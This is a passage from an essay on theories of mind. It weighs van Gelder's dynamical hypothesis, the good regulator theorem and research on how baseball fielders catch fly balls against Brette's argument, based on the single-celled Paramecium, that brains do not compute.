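The angle φ measures how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's. It is 0 degrees for mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for alternating movement. Suppose a small disturbance moves φ from 180 to 170 degrees. If a and b are both 1, the right-hand side of the equation is +0.51, so φ goes back up to 180. If b is only 0.2, the right-hand side is −0.04, so φ drifts away from 180 and ends at 0. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and when it drops below a quarter, the fingers switch from alternating to mirror-image movement,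 although the model contains no command to switch.

By 1998 van Gelder had generalized these examples into the dynamical hypothesis. He claimed that for every kind of thinking, at the highest level relevant to explaining it, there is a set of quantities in the thinker that change together, and that psychologists should explain that thinking with the mathematics of such systems. A system is dynamical in his sense if distances between its states matter. For example, raising the governor's arms by two degrees closes the valve further than raising them by one. The symbols 0 and 1 on Turing's tape are different, but there is no meaningful distance between them.

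The computer scientist Alan Bundy asked which quantities and equations would describe van Gelder writing his own article. Wagging fingers is so different from choosing an argument that success in modelling the first is little evidence about modelling the second, though van Gelder could answer that research had only begun. Dennett pointed out that a trained acrobat and a drunk bumping into things are equally dynamical. To explain why evolution produced animals more like the acrobat, we have to say when an animal is getting things right, and we can't work that out from equations of motion alone.

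### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

In 1998 Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that dynamicists are mistaken to think they have done without inner stand-ins. The valve has to open or close according to the engine's speed, but only the arms connect it to that speed. On Bechtel's view, the arm angle stands in for the speed, and we can't explain how the governor works without saying so. He appeals to a version of Newell's definition of designation, in which one thing designates another for any process that takes the first as input and so behaves in a way that depends on the second. Van Gelder's definition of representation is similar.

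A simple experiment supports Bechtel's view. If you held the arms up by hand while the engine was running at the right speed, the valve would close and the engine would slow down, as if it had been going too fast. Baker and colleagues' strictest usage requires this kind of evidence. But Newell's definition is too broad. The flow of steam depends on the valve opening, and through it on the engine's speed, so relative to the steam, the valve opening would represent the speed too. Almost any link in a chain of causes would qualify. Ramsey, who thinks a state is a representation only if it does the job of one, could say that the arms merely transmit force.

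The ecological psychologist Sabrina Golonka, who had long liked van Gelder's argument, conceded in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel may have refuted his claim about representations. She then pointed out that patterns in light and sound meet the same definition of a representation, because animals use them to deal with the things that produced them. Those patterns are outside the animal, so someone can accept representations in this sense without accepting an inner model.

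The governor has a representation in Bechtel's sense, but that sense is so broad that finding representations in brains tells us little about thinking. A stricter test is whether a system can use a representation offline. The governor fails this test because its arms can't stay at the angle for one speed while the engine runs at another, whereas the fly's compass can hold a heading in the dark.

### Eliasmith on the wrong exemplar

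Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, asks how the governor is supposed to relate to a mind. Van Gelder suggests that it could have the same role for dynamicists as the Turing machine has for those who think the mind manipulates symbols. But the Turing machine is a mathematical object that defines a class, and one can prove that other devices are equivalent to it. The governor is a physical machine, and van Gelder gives no test for whether a brain is relevantly similar to it. It is also not a basic component, as a unit is in a neural network. It is therefore only an illustration, and Eliasmith thinks connectionists had already made the points it illustrates.

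This is fair to the 1995 argument. Van Gelder's later definition, which uses distances between states, does provide a test, but it is not based on the governor.

Eliasmith also objects to van Gelder's narrow use of "computation". Van Gelder reserves the word for symbol manipulation, which puts connectionists on his side even though they regard their networks as computing. Busemeyer and Townsend also describe their own theory in terms of "computations" that a neural system carries out. Van Gelder allows that dynamical models can contain representations, which might be resting states or paths between them, and Eliasmith asks why the governor would then not have them too. The hunger model is also a weaker example than the governor because, while an engineer can measure the angle of the governor's arm with a protractor, nobody knows what to measure in a brain to find the strength of a preference.

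### Dynamical and computational at once

Van Gelder accepts that a laptop's circuits are a dynamical system, since their voltages change continuously. He claims only that the laptop is a digital computer at the level that explains how it calculates your taxes, and that people are not digital computers at the level that explains how they think. He also accepts that dynamical systems can compute in ways that digital computers don't. So by 1998 he was arguing only against the view that thinking is digital computation, and much of the computational theory is compatible with that argument.

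Some systems fit both descriptions at the same level. In 2007 Phattanasri, Hillel Chiel and Randall Beer simulated the evolution of simple creatures that smelled food and had to open their mouths only for the edible kind. The pairing of smells and foods reversed without warning, so a creature had to learn from its mistakes. The simplest successful creatures had three neurons, whose activity changed smoothly according to coupled equations. The researchers noted the state of the neurons at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, and found that the states fell into a few clusters. They listed which cluster followed which and got a table much like the clerk's, with one cycle of states for each pairing of smells and foods. The table describes what the creature is keeping track of as its neurons follow the equations.

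The governor has no such table because it settles towards a single resting state and keeps no memory that distinguishes one past from another. A system that changes smoothly can still have such a memory. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, concludes that a full account of cognition will need both kinds of description, and that the main problem is to understand how structures that process information emerge in dynamical systems. Researchers already use both to describe the fly's steering circuit.

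### Must a good regulator be a model?

Van Gelder's view seems to conflict with a theorem that Conant and Ashby published 25 years earlier in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded from the theorem that the brain must model its environment if it is a successful and efficient regulator.

An engine with three valve settings is enough to show what they proved:

| Load | Valve narrow | Valve wide | Valve shut |
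|---|---|---|---|
| Light | steady | too fast | stopped |
| Heavy | too slow | steady | stopped |

A regulator chooses a setting for each load, perhaps partly at random. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose heavy and light loads are equally common, and the regulator always chooses "wide" for a heavy load, but for a light one chooses "narrow" nine times in ten and "wide" one time in ten. The engine is then steady 95 per cent of the time, and the entropy is 0.29.

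The proof starts from the fact that making unequal probabilities more unequal always lowers entropy. If a regulator's random choices under one load lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting some probability from one choice to the other. In this example, it should stop choosing "wide" for light loads, which brings the entropy to zero. So under any given load, all the choices of a best regulator must lead to the same outcome. It can make the same choice every time without changing the result, so the simplest best regulator does one definite thing for each state of the system.

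Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because one can write its actions as a function of the system's states. The valve is narrow when the load is light and wide when it is heavy. They had first looked for a stricter definition. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model, but they found no natural boundary between it and a relief map with exaggerated mountains, a subway map, or much stranger transformations. They admitted that one could make practically any assertion true by adjusting the definition.

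The theorem's definition of a model is so weak that a regulator that always keeps the valve shut satisfies it. The engine never runs, so the outcome never varies and the entropy is zero. The function sends every load to "shut", so this regulator counts as a model of the engine, though it contains no information about the engine. The theorem also doesn't require any inner state that stands for the load, or any ability to predict. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *good regulator theorem* notes concerns that the proof doesn't fully support the paper's title.

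Watt's governor isn't a best regulator even by this standard. Each valve opening corresponds to one arm angle, and each angle to one steady speed. A heavier load needs a wider opening, so the arms stay lower and the engine runs slower. In the earlier example it might settle at 54 turns a minute instead of 60. Conant and Ashby expected this of any regulator that waits for an error before acting. They compare a cow that produces more heat once its blood has cooled with one that starts when its skin feels cold air, before its blood cools.

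Control engineers have a stronger result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. For a broad class of systems, a regulator that cancels a type of disturbance exactly must contain something that can generate that type of disturbance. To cancel a constant extra load, for example, a governor could have a part that keeps opening the valve as long as the engine runs below 60 turns a minute. Once the engine reaches that speed, the part stays at a setting that matches the load, although nothing in the device measures the load. This part is closer to an inner model than anything in Watt's governor, but unlike Craik's organism, it can't try out a load that hasn't arrived.

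Conant and Ashby wrote that there was no longer any question that the brain "must" model its environment. But their proof shows only that a brain would respond to each situation in one definite way if it were the best and simplest possible regulator. That is compatible with Hull's theory, which explained a rat's path through a maze by habits that tie a response to a stimulus.

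## Catching a fly ball without predicting where it lands

Watt's governor regulates an engine without calculating. Unlike the governor, a baseball outfielder has a brain that could calculate, and seems to need it to reach the right place in the few seconds before a high ball comes down. Psychologists and physicists have argued since the 1960s about how fielders do this, and they call it the outfielder problem.

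### Three theories

The most obvious theory is that fielders predict where the ball will land, which fits Craik's idea of thought. On this theory, the brain estimates the ball's position and speed early in its flight, uses an internal model of how thrown things move to work out where it will come down, and sends the fielder there.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that fielders can catch a fly ball without predicting where it will land. The ball climbs in the fielder's view as it approaches, and the fielder runs forwards or backwards so that it keeps climbing at a steady rate. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation, because the fielder cancels any change in the speed of the climb. For balls hit to one side, Chapman added a second rule, that the fielder also keeps the ball in the same compass direction. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions, since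 a ship that gets closer while staying on the same bearing is on course to hit theirs.

In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser suggested that fielders use one rule instead of two. On their theory, the linear optical trajectory, the fielder runs so that the ball's image travels in a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* calls both theories "prospective control", because the fielder only has to move in a certain way relative to the ball's present motion.

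### Why a steady climb leads to a catch

The tangent of the ball's elevation angle has to climb steadily. This tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains it with an imaginary screen in front of the fielder. If the screen is one metre away, the tangent equals the height of the ball's image in metres.

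Suppose there is no air drag and the ball leaves the bat at eye level. If it stays up for a time T, its height at time t is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the strength of gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, its distance from a fielder standing at the landing point is v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance removes T − t and leaves:

tangent of the elevation angle = gt/(2v)

Since g and v do not change, the tangent rises at a constant rate. A ball that starts with upward and horizontal speeds of 20 metres per second each stays up for about 4 seconds and lands 80 metres away, taking g as 10 metres per second squared. The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still.

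| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 90 m | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

For the fielder at 80 m, the tangent rises by 0.25 every second. For the fielder at 90 m, its rise slows down, which is the signal to run in. For the fielder at 70 m, its rise speeds up, which is the signal to run back. If this fielder stayed still, the ball would pass overhead after three and a half seconds.

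A running fielder can catch the ball by keeping the tangent rising at any steady rate, not just 0.25 per second. A fielder who starts at 90 m and runs in at 2.5 metres per second arrives as the ball does, and sees the tangent rise by 0.22 every second. One who starts at 70 m and runs back at the same speed sees it rise by 0.29. This works because if the tangent always equals some constant c times the time t, the fielder's distance from the ball equals its height divided by ct, so both reach zero together. The argument doesn't depend on gravity or the shape of the flight, so the rule also works for a ball slowed by air drag, provided the fielder can run fast enough to keep the rate steady.

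### Impossible fly balls

All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths, so researchers can't tell them apart using films of ordinary catches. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren avoided this problem by using virtual reality. According to Brown University, where they did the work, eight baseball players and four softball players put on headsets and chased computer-generated balls around a room about 12 m square. The researchers altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so it followed a path no real ball could take, and recorded the movements of each player's head and glove.

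A fielder who relied on a model of how real balls fly would have expected the wrong landing point. A fielder who kept the ball's image on a straight line would have had to change their sideways running too, because that rule links sideways movement to forward and backward movement. The players ran forwards or backwards as needed to cancel the optical acceleration, which fits Chapman's theory. The result is strong evidence against the idea that fielders predict the landing point once and then run to it, but weaker evidence against the idea that they keep making new predictions during the flight.

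Fielders' mistakes also support Chapman. Even professionals sometimes stagger about under a ball hit almost straight up. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) traces this to the ball's spin, which can bend its path so sharply that a fielder who follows the rule runs one way and then has to turn back. A fielder who could predict where the ball would land would have no reason to do this. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the 2008 paper as evidence that fielders keep optical acceleration at zero even in extreme cases.

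### Two routes to the same running path

Whether a rule or a prediction works better depends on the kind of error the catcher faces. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues simulated both kinds of catcher in *No free lunch in ball catching* (2018). The predictive catcher did better when random errors affected what it perceived or how it moved, but it failed when its model left out something such as air drag. Chapman's rule coped with drag but not with random errors. One likely reason is that the rule depends on small changes between glimpses, which random errors can easily hide, while a predictive catcher can average over many glimpses.

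The predictive simulated catcher also worked with positions and speeds, while the other used angles alone. Höfer and colleagues proved that the angles can't support the usual kind of prediction, because the current angles don't determine the next ones. A distant, fast ball and a nearby, slow one can look the same for a moment and then move differently. A fielder who uses only angles therefore doesn't need to estimate distance, but loses the ability to look ahead.

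Yet a catcher that looks ahead can behave like one that doesn't. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) built a simulated catcher that keeps an estimate of where the ball is and how uncertain that estimate is. It plans the run most likely to end in a catch with the least effort, takes the first step, and then plans again. They set its top speed from Usain Bolt's sprint data and made it slower when running backwards. They did not program any of the rules into it. When the ball flew 15 m in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 m from the landing point, the tangent rose steadily, the bearing stayed within 5 degrees, and the ball's image followed a straight line. Psychologists had taken these patterns as evidence that people don't predict.

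A program can also arrive at Chapman's rule without a model of the ball. Höfer and colleagues rewarded a learning program for catching and let it search for any way of turning camera images into running, and it found the rule. So, as with children's past tenses, behaviour that fits the rule doesn't show what process produced it.

Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, think that realistic errors and delays can show whether people use an internal model or only a rule. They simulated a person walking to intercept a target that moves along the ground, which psychologists usually explain by the rule of keeping the target at a constant bearing. With small errors and no delay, a walker with an internal model and a walker with only the rule took almost identical paths. With delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds, which are normal for people,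 the walker with only the rule began to miss as soon as the errors grew a little, while the one with a model still succeeded at least three times in four. They conclude that people, who intercept things reliably, must have some kind of internal model.

However, their simulated rule-follower was at a disadvantage because it reacted to each noisy glimpse as it came. A walker could reduce the errors by averaging the last few glimpses, without any model of the target. Coping with delays may not require a model either. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* (Bingham, 2021) describes a way of guiding the hand to an object by the time left before contact instead of the distance, and shows that this method stays stable despite nerve delays.

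### A ball under stronger gravity

A fielder with a model of falling objects should make particular mistakes if gravity changes. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) tested for these mistakes in virtual reality. A football came from 40 m away and landed about three and a half seconds later, 3 m from where the participant had started. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger.

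Their model predicts where the ball will land and how much time is left. At launch, the time is:

time left = (2 × ball's diameter × rate of climb in view) ÷ (g × ball's apparent size)

A ball 22 cm wide and 40 m away looks about 0.0055 radians wide. If it climbs in view at 0.43 radians per second, the time left is (2 × 0.22 × 0.43) ÷ (9.81 × 0.0055), or 3.5 seconds. If gravity were 10 per cent stronger, a ball would have to be launched 10 per cent faster to stay up just as long. It would also climb 10 per cent faster in view, so someone who assumed normal gravity would expect 3.85 seconds.

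The 11 people whose data were analysed ran as if they made a milder version of this mistake. In stronger gravity they steered further away from the ball, as though they had more time, whereas Chapman's rule would have sent them towards it. The predictive model fitted best when it assumed that people gave normal gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the gravity they were seeing 81 per cent. Adding adjustable settings to Chapman's rule did not make it fit as well.

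This is the best evidence so far for prediction in catching, and it doesn't contradict the Brown experiment, since the two theories predict nearly the same paths under normal gravity. But every ball landed 3 m away, so nobody had to run far. The ball also vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it was back at eye level, which may have encouraged them to keep track of time.

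Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that people don't need to represent gravity itself, since the visual system could be tuned to it. But in their account the fielder still has an estimate of where and when the ball will land, and that estimate represents a future event.

### Losing sight of the ball

Chapman's rule stops working when the fielder looks away, because the fielder can no longer see the ball's climb and keep it steady. People seldom choose to look away. Inside Science reports that runners watched the ball for more than 90 per cent of its flight, even when they couldn't catch it, until they realised they couldn't. But in the 1954 World Series Willie Mays turned his back on a ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, some researchers argue that fielders like Mays look at the ball,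 predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait.

Belousov and colleagues gave their simulated catcher a similar problem, a ball flying over its head too fast for it to reach by running backwards. The catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked round again when it was close. Its path followed none of the rules, and it could make the catch only by relying on its estimate of the ball's flight while it wasn't watching. This shows that prediction would be useful to someone in Mays's position, but not that Mays used it.

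Experiments that hide the target give mixed results. For a thesis at Brown, Zhao (2015) had people walk to intercept a moving target that sometimes disappeared. They missed more often and by a greater distance when it was hidden. They learnt to allow for a coming change in the target's speed, but when it was hidden they turned by the same angle each time instead of adjusting to the change. A learnt turn can partly replace a prediction, and Zhao found no evidence that people used an internal model of the target's motion.

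Expectations about gravity do seem to affect how people judge where a falling ball lands. In *Embeddedness of Earth's gravity in visual perception* (Deeb and Domini, 2024), people watched a virtual ball roll off a 7 cm ledge and then marked where it had landed. The ball fell as it would on Mercury, Earth or Jupiter, but the researchers adjusted its rolling speed so that it traced the same curve in all three cases. For a curve that ended 55 mm from the edge, someone who combined the ball's speed with Earth's gravity would expect about 33 mm for the slow Mercury ball and 88 mm for the fast Jupiter ball. People's answers shifted in those directions. The effect disappeared when the whole scene was upside down and the ball "fell" upwards, so it wasn't just that faster balls seem to go further. The fall lasted less than a fifth of a second, too short for people to guide their movements by watching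 it, and they may rely on expectations about gravity mainly in such cases.

Even walking requires people to act on things they have stopped looking at. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes studies of hikers on rough ground, who look at where their feet will be about a second and a half later, so their eyes have often moved on before the foot comes down. They also choose routes that are flatter over the next five steps or so, even if these are longer.

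### Gibson: information in the light

Chapman's rule became a favourite example for James Gibson's followers, the ecological psychologists. In books published in 1966 and 1979, Gibson rejected Helmholtz's idea that vision starts from a poor, flat image that the brain has to repair by inference. A still eye may get an ambiguous image, but the way the light changes as an animal moves is rich in information. For example, when you walk forwards, everything in view streams outwards from the point you are heading for, so you can steer towards a door by keeping that point on the door.

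Gibson used the word "invariant" for a pattern that stays the same while everything else in view changes. One example is the steady climb of the ball's image, from which the fielder can tell that they are on course. He also thought that animals perceive affordances. *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) defines these as opportunities for behaviour that result from the fit between an animal and its environment. A step affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby.

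Whether a ball is catchable is also an affordance, but Chapman's rule covers only how to run, not whether the fielder can reach the ball in time. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge this from optical acceleration too, and found that they don't. In a model like Aguado and López-Moliner's, the fielder could simply divide the distance to the landing point by the time left to get the speed needed. Ecological psychologists would look for a pattern in the light that gives the same answer directly.

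Suppose, though, that fielders do follow Chapman's rule. Some state of the fielder's brain must then vary with the change in the ball's climb and make the legs speed up or slow down. If a researcher altered that state, the fielder would run the wrong way. The state is therefore a representation even in the strictest sense neuroscientists use, though it represents only a feature of the view and not the place where the ball will land. The rule also works for any ball, and engineers have programmed it into robots. So following it could count as computation over a representation about as modest as the angle of the governor's arms. Gibsonians answer that a fielder who is sensitive to a pattern in the light perceives the ball directly, and that nothing in the head has to stand in for it. For a ball in full view, it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between these descriptions.

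### Brooks: robots without maps

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to show that machines could behave intelligently "without representation". An earlier robot, Shakey, was very slow because it used camera images to build an inner description of its room, then planned its route within that description before moving. Brooks built his robots in layers, each linking sensors to motors without a central model. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer steered it away from anything nearby, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that its sensors picked out.

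Jonathan Connell, a student in the same laboratory, built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, with no signal from the rest of the robot that the arm had found a can. Brooks concluded that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to store what it saw.

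That works as long as the thing is there to look at. Maja Matarić, another of Brooks's students, wanted a robot to return to places it had visited, so she gave it a kind of map. Her robot, Toto, assigned a small program to each landmark it met and linked it to the programs for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a person switched on the program for that place, and a signal spread from it through the links and guided the robot there. Toto still had no central planner, but it had inner states that stood for places it couldn't currently sense, connected much like the graph that some researchers attribute to rats.

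### Tasks that are hungry for representations

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio generalised this objection. They accepted that Brooks's robots and similar cases do without inner models, but thought critics of representation had chosen tasks in which the relevant thing is always present and easy to detect. They called two other kinds of task "representation-hungry". In the first, the thing is absent, imaginary or only possible, as when someone plans next year's holiday or wonders what would have happened if they had taken the earlier train. In the second, it is present but abstract. Someone rescuing valuables from a burning house might take a passport, a ring and a painting, which share no pattern of light that could guide their hand.

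Baseball also has such tasks. Before the pitch, an outfielder may move a few steps to the left because this batter tends to hit that way. With no ball in the air, there is no climb to cancel, so the fielder has to rely on information about hits that haven't happened. A fielder may also move because the coach has just mentioned that the batter has a sore wrist. Habit is unlikely to explain that move, as with the bus passenger who leans after a friend's warning. The rat's look-ahead sequences, which trace a path before the rat takes it, are the same kind of case in an animal without language.

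Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin replied in 2014 that representation-hungry tasks can't settle the argument. In their view, an absent thing influences people through what they have learnt about it, and we need to call the result a representation only if we already need representations to explain simpler abilities. They are right that an absent thing can affect us without anything inside us standing for it, as a knife does when it leaves a scar. But a scar doesn't guide a range of actions, whereas what the coach said about the batter's wrist could lead the fielder to move in, warn a teammate or, if the batter is on their own side, suggest a different batter. The fielder can also find out that the coach was wrong. A state that can be corrected and can guide many different actions does what computationalists want a representation to do, and Chapman's rule doesn't show how to manage without one.

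## Paramecium: the case for starting from living things

Brette, the critic of predictive coding, thinks that theories of the mind should start from a living thing that has no brain, the single-celled *Paramecium*. It is a tenth to a third of a millimetre long, lives in ponds and feeds on bacteria. It swims by beating thousands of hair-like cilia, and it avoids obstacles and finds food without any neurons.

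### Backing away from a wall

*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* (Brette, 2021) describes what happens when the cell swims into something. Like a neuron, the cell keeps its inside at a slightly negative voltage compared with the water around it. It also keeps its calcium level at least 500 times lower than the water's. A knock on the front opens channels in the membrane that let calcium in, which makes the inside less negative. If the voltage changes enough, it opens other channels along the cilia, and more calcium rushes in. This is an action potential, the same sort of electrical event as a neuron's spike.

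The calcium reverses the beat of the cilia, so the cell swims backwards. Within milliseconds the incoming calcium shuts the channels again. Potassium leaving the cell restores the voltage, and the cell binds the calcium or pumps it out. The cilia at the front return to their normal beat before those at the rear, and the cell turns and sets off again. In mutants whose ciliary channels don't work, a touch reverses only the cilia near the spot touched, so in a normal cell the voltage change must carry the effect to the rest.

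The cell doesn't choose its new direction. It seems always to turn towards the side away from its mouth, but it also spins about its long axis as it swims, so the new direction depends on how far it has rotated when it turns. If a wall blocks three-quarters of the possible directions and each turn is in a random direction, a single try fails three times in four, but the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent.

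The same reaction guides the cell to good places. Weak acid attracts *Paramecium*, perhaps because it can be a sign of bacteria. A cell swims into a drop of it without reacting, then backs off each time it reaches the edge, and so stays inside. It backs off from an alkaline drop on the way in. The cells breathe out carbon dioxide, which makes the water slightly acid, so they also gather round one another. A cell drops directions that turn out badly and tries others at random, which Brette compares to natural selection. He points out that none of this fits the usual accounts of control, since the cell has no model for planning a route and doesn't steer towards a goal by reducing an error, as Watt's governor does.

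### Whether the cell learns

*Paramecium* adjusts to its surroundings. Extra potassium in the water can stop it reacting to anything, but within a couple of hours it behaves normally again. Cells moved to warmer water take about as long to start preferring the new temperature. A cell trapped in a tube too narrow to turn round in repeatedly backs a short way from the dead end for about a minute, then suddenly swims backwards for several millimetres.

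It is harder to show that a cell can learn to associate two things. In the early 1950s the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a platinum wire into a dish of *Paramecium*, smearing it with bacteria every third time. When she later dipped the clean wire, more cells clung to it than before. Repeatedly dipping a clean wire had no such effect. Critics objected that bacteria had come off into the water and that the cells were staying near food. Other researchers ran the experiment in the dark, where the cells couldn't have seen the wire, and got the same result. Brette suspects that feeding made the cells sluggish and more inclined to cling to things.

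Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) defend Gelber in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. They point out that her cells remembered for three hours after spaced training but not after crammed training, and that bees and people also tend to remember better after spaced training. This pattern suggests learning, but the result in the dark still counts against the cells having learnt about the wire.

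A stronger case dates from 1979, when Todd Hennessey and colleagues played a tone under the cells and gave them an electric shock midway through. At first the cells backed off only at the shock, but after a few trials they backed off when the tone began. They could learn to react to a tone of 300 hertz or to one of 500, and the reaction faded when the tone came without shocks. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that the experiment did not rule out simpler effects, such as shocks making the cells more excitable in general. General excitability would not easily explain why the cells reacted to one pitch in particular, and Brette accepts the result as a real case of learning.

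Gallistel, who had argued that brains must store numbers in molecules, is one of Gelber's defenders. A single cell has no synapses, so if it can learn, it must store what it has learnt somewhere else. Gershman and colleagues suggest that animals may have inherited such a store from single-celled ancestors, and describe learning as extracting information from experience and saving it for later computation. Brette studies Paramecium to get away from computation, but the cell is also evidence for one of the most thoroughly computational theories of memory. What it shows depends on how it stores the link between tone and shock, which nobody knows.

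### Nobody sets the connections

Brette argues against the computer model in his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026). In *Brains beyond computers* (2026), he finds it ironic that a science which set out to expel God and magic from the study of the mind insists that the brain is a machine, because a machine is something that somebody made for a purpose.

In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette applies this to the idea that the brain is programmable. A system is programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a chosen way. For the brain, the program would presumably be the strengths of its connections, so Brette asks who sets them. Evolution doesn't, because genes specify proteins and constrain how a brain grows, but contain no map of its connections. Evolution also has no goal, so saying that it programmed the brain brings back a designer. Learning doesn't set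 the strengths freely either, since it changes connections only in certain ways, which is why a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

McCulloch and Pitts's networks, too, can compute anything, but only if someone chooses the weights. Brette adds that a modeller decides which quantities are fixed settings and which are changing states, whereas in a brain, connection strengths are changing states like everything else. He notes that a heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it up, yet nobody calls the heap a computer. He concludes that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer.

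The argument works against the claim that evolution wrote a program, but it proves less about people. By Brette's own definition, a person who can follow written instructions is programmable, as Turing's clerk was. Brette could answer that the clerk's ability to follow instructions doesn't mean the clerk's brain works by following them. On the Brain Inspired podcast, he said that computation is one kind of behaviour, but behaviour in general is not computation. Pushing with the left foot, then the right, and repeating looks like an algorithm for riding a bicycle, but a child who follows it exactly will fall off.

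Computationalists can give up programmability altogether, since an adding machine computes without it. Brette agrees that the real question is whether the brain computes.

### Symbols that stay put

Brette's answer starts with a clerk doing long multiplication on paper. The clerk writes down intermediate results and comes back to them, so the figures must not change in the meantime. Early machines used gears because a gear stays where you leave it. Electronic computers need circuits with two stable states, and pass signals on only after these circuits have settled. Building such circuits took great ingenuity, so Brette thinks philosophers who find computation in every rock must have missed something. He says neurons never settle in this way. Their voltages fluctuate constantly, and they affect one another all the time.

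This is a reasonable account of digital computing, but it leaves out systems that compute with changing quantities. The fly's steering circuit adds waves of activity as they move, and its compass can still hold a heading in the dark. Brette accepts that stable states can emerge in a living system, and his example is the cell itself. Proteins in a mouse's hippocampus have a half-life of about a week, so only about a sixteenth of the original ones remain after four weeks, yet the neurons keep their shape. He argues from this, against Gallistel, that a memory could survive in the way a system is organised even if none of its molecules did. But if stable states can arise like this, the brain may compute with some of them, and researchers have to find out case by case where it does.

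Brette also objects that computation leaves out time. A digital clock contains a counter, but the same counter could count anything. The clock tells the time only because something physical drives the counter at a steady rate, and that isn't part of the computation. Timing also matters in catching a ball, where the right answer is useless if it comes a second late. Any theory of how brains guide action therefore has to include how long their processes take, but such a theory can still say that brains compute.

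### Information for whom?

Brette objects that "information" and "coding" describe the researcher's point of view, not the animal's. A book informs a reader who already knows the language, but nobody could find the information by examining the ink. Likewise, a scientist who observes both a sound's location and a neuron's activity can match one to the other, but the rest of the brain receives only the activity.

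Brette came to this view while studying how animals locate sounds. Some researchers held that each neuron encodes a position, and others that the average activity of each side of the brain does. Both groups had the same recordings and found the correlations they expected. Brette concluded that the question could not be answered without asking what the neurons' activity does next, for instance how it makes the head turn. He regards spikes as actions rather than symbols. In *Paramecium*, one can follow the effects from the collision to the turn without deciding what the action potential stands for.

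He also complains that scientists change the meaning of "information" partway through an argument. They start from animals knowing things about the world, then measure a correlation, which is not knowledge. This is a fair criticism of much published work, and it agrees with Baker and colleagues' strictest usage. But some experiments meet that standard, such as those in which researchers switched on a mouse's place cells or moved a fly's goal bump.

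A state also doesn't need an observer in order to have a purpose, if evolution can supply one, as Millikan holds. *Paramecium*'s action potential presumably evolved because backing off kept its ancestors out of trouble. If an experimenter triggers it with an electrode in open water, the cell backs away from nothing, and the reaction has failed to serve the purpose it evolved for. Saying that the state wrongly represented danger ahead may be fair, but it adds little to the explanation in terms of calcium and cilia. Talk of representation explains more in the case of a rat whose place cells trace a path to somewhere the rat is not.

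### A community of cells

Brette proposes seeing the brain as a developing community of living cells instead of an assembly of components. Every neuron descends from single-celled ancestors that had to feed and escape danger on their own, so he wants to understand thinking as the collective behaviour of such cells. He also thinks living things have goals of their own because they must keep taking in energy or fall apart, whereas a machine's goals come from whoever built it.

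*Paramecium* shows what he means by organisation. Two cells that join to mate sometimes fail to separate and fuse into one cell with two mouths. This double cell divides into more double cells, although it has the same genes as a single cell. New cilia line up with the cilia already there, so the parent's body passes on a pattern that its genes don't specify. On this view, genes limit what a body can become but are not a plan of it.

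None of this rules out computation, because the members of the community might compute. *Molecular circuits for associative learning* points out that reactions inside a cell can work like logic gates or small neural networks, and that chemistry can in principle carry out any computation. But this is weak evidence that *Paramecium* computes. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming*, a study of the cell trapped in a narrow tube, treats its switch to long retreats as a question about information processing in the cell. Something must change during that minute, which could be a tally of failed attempts or a slow drift in the membrane that happens to help. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the change depends on the number of failures or only on the time.

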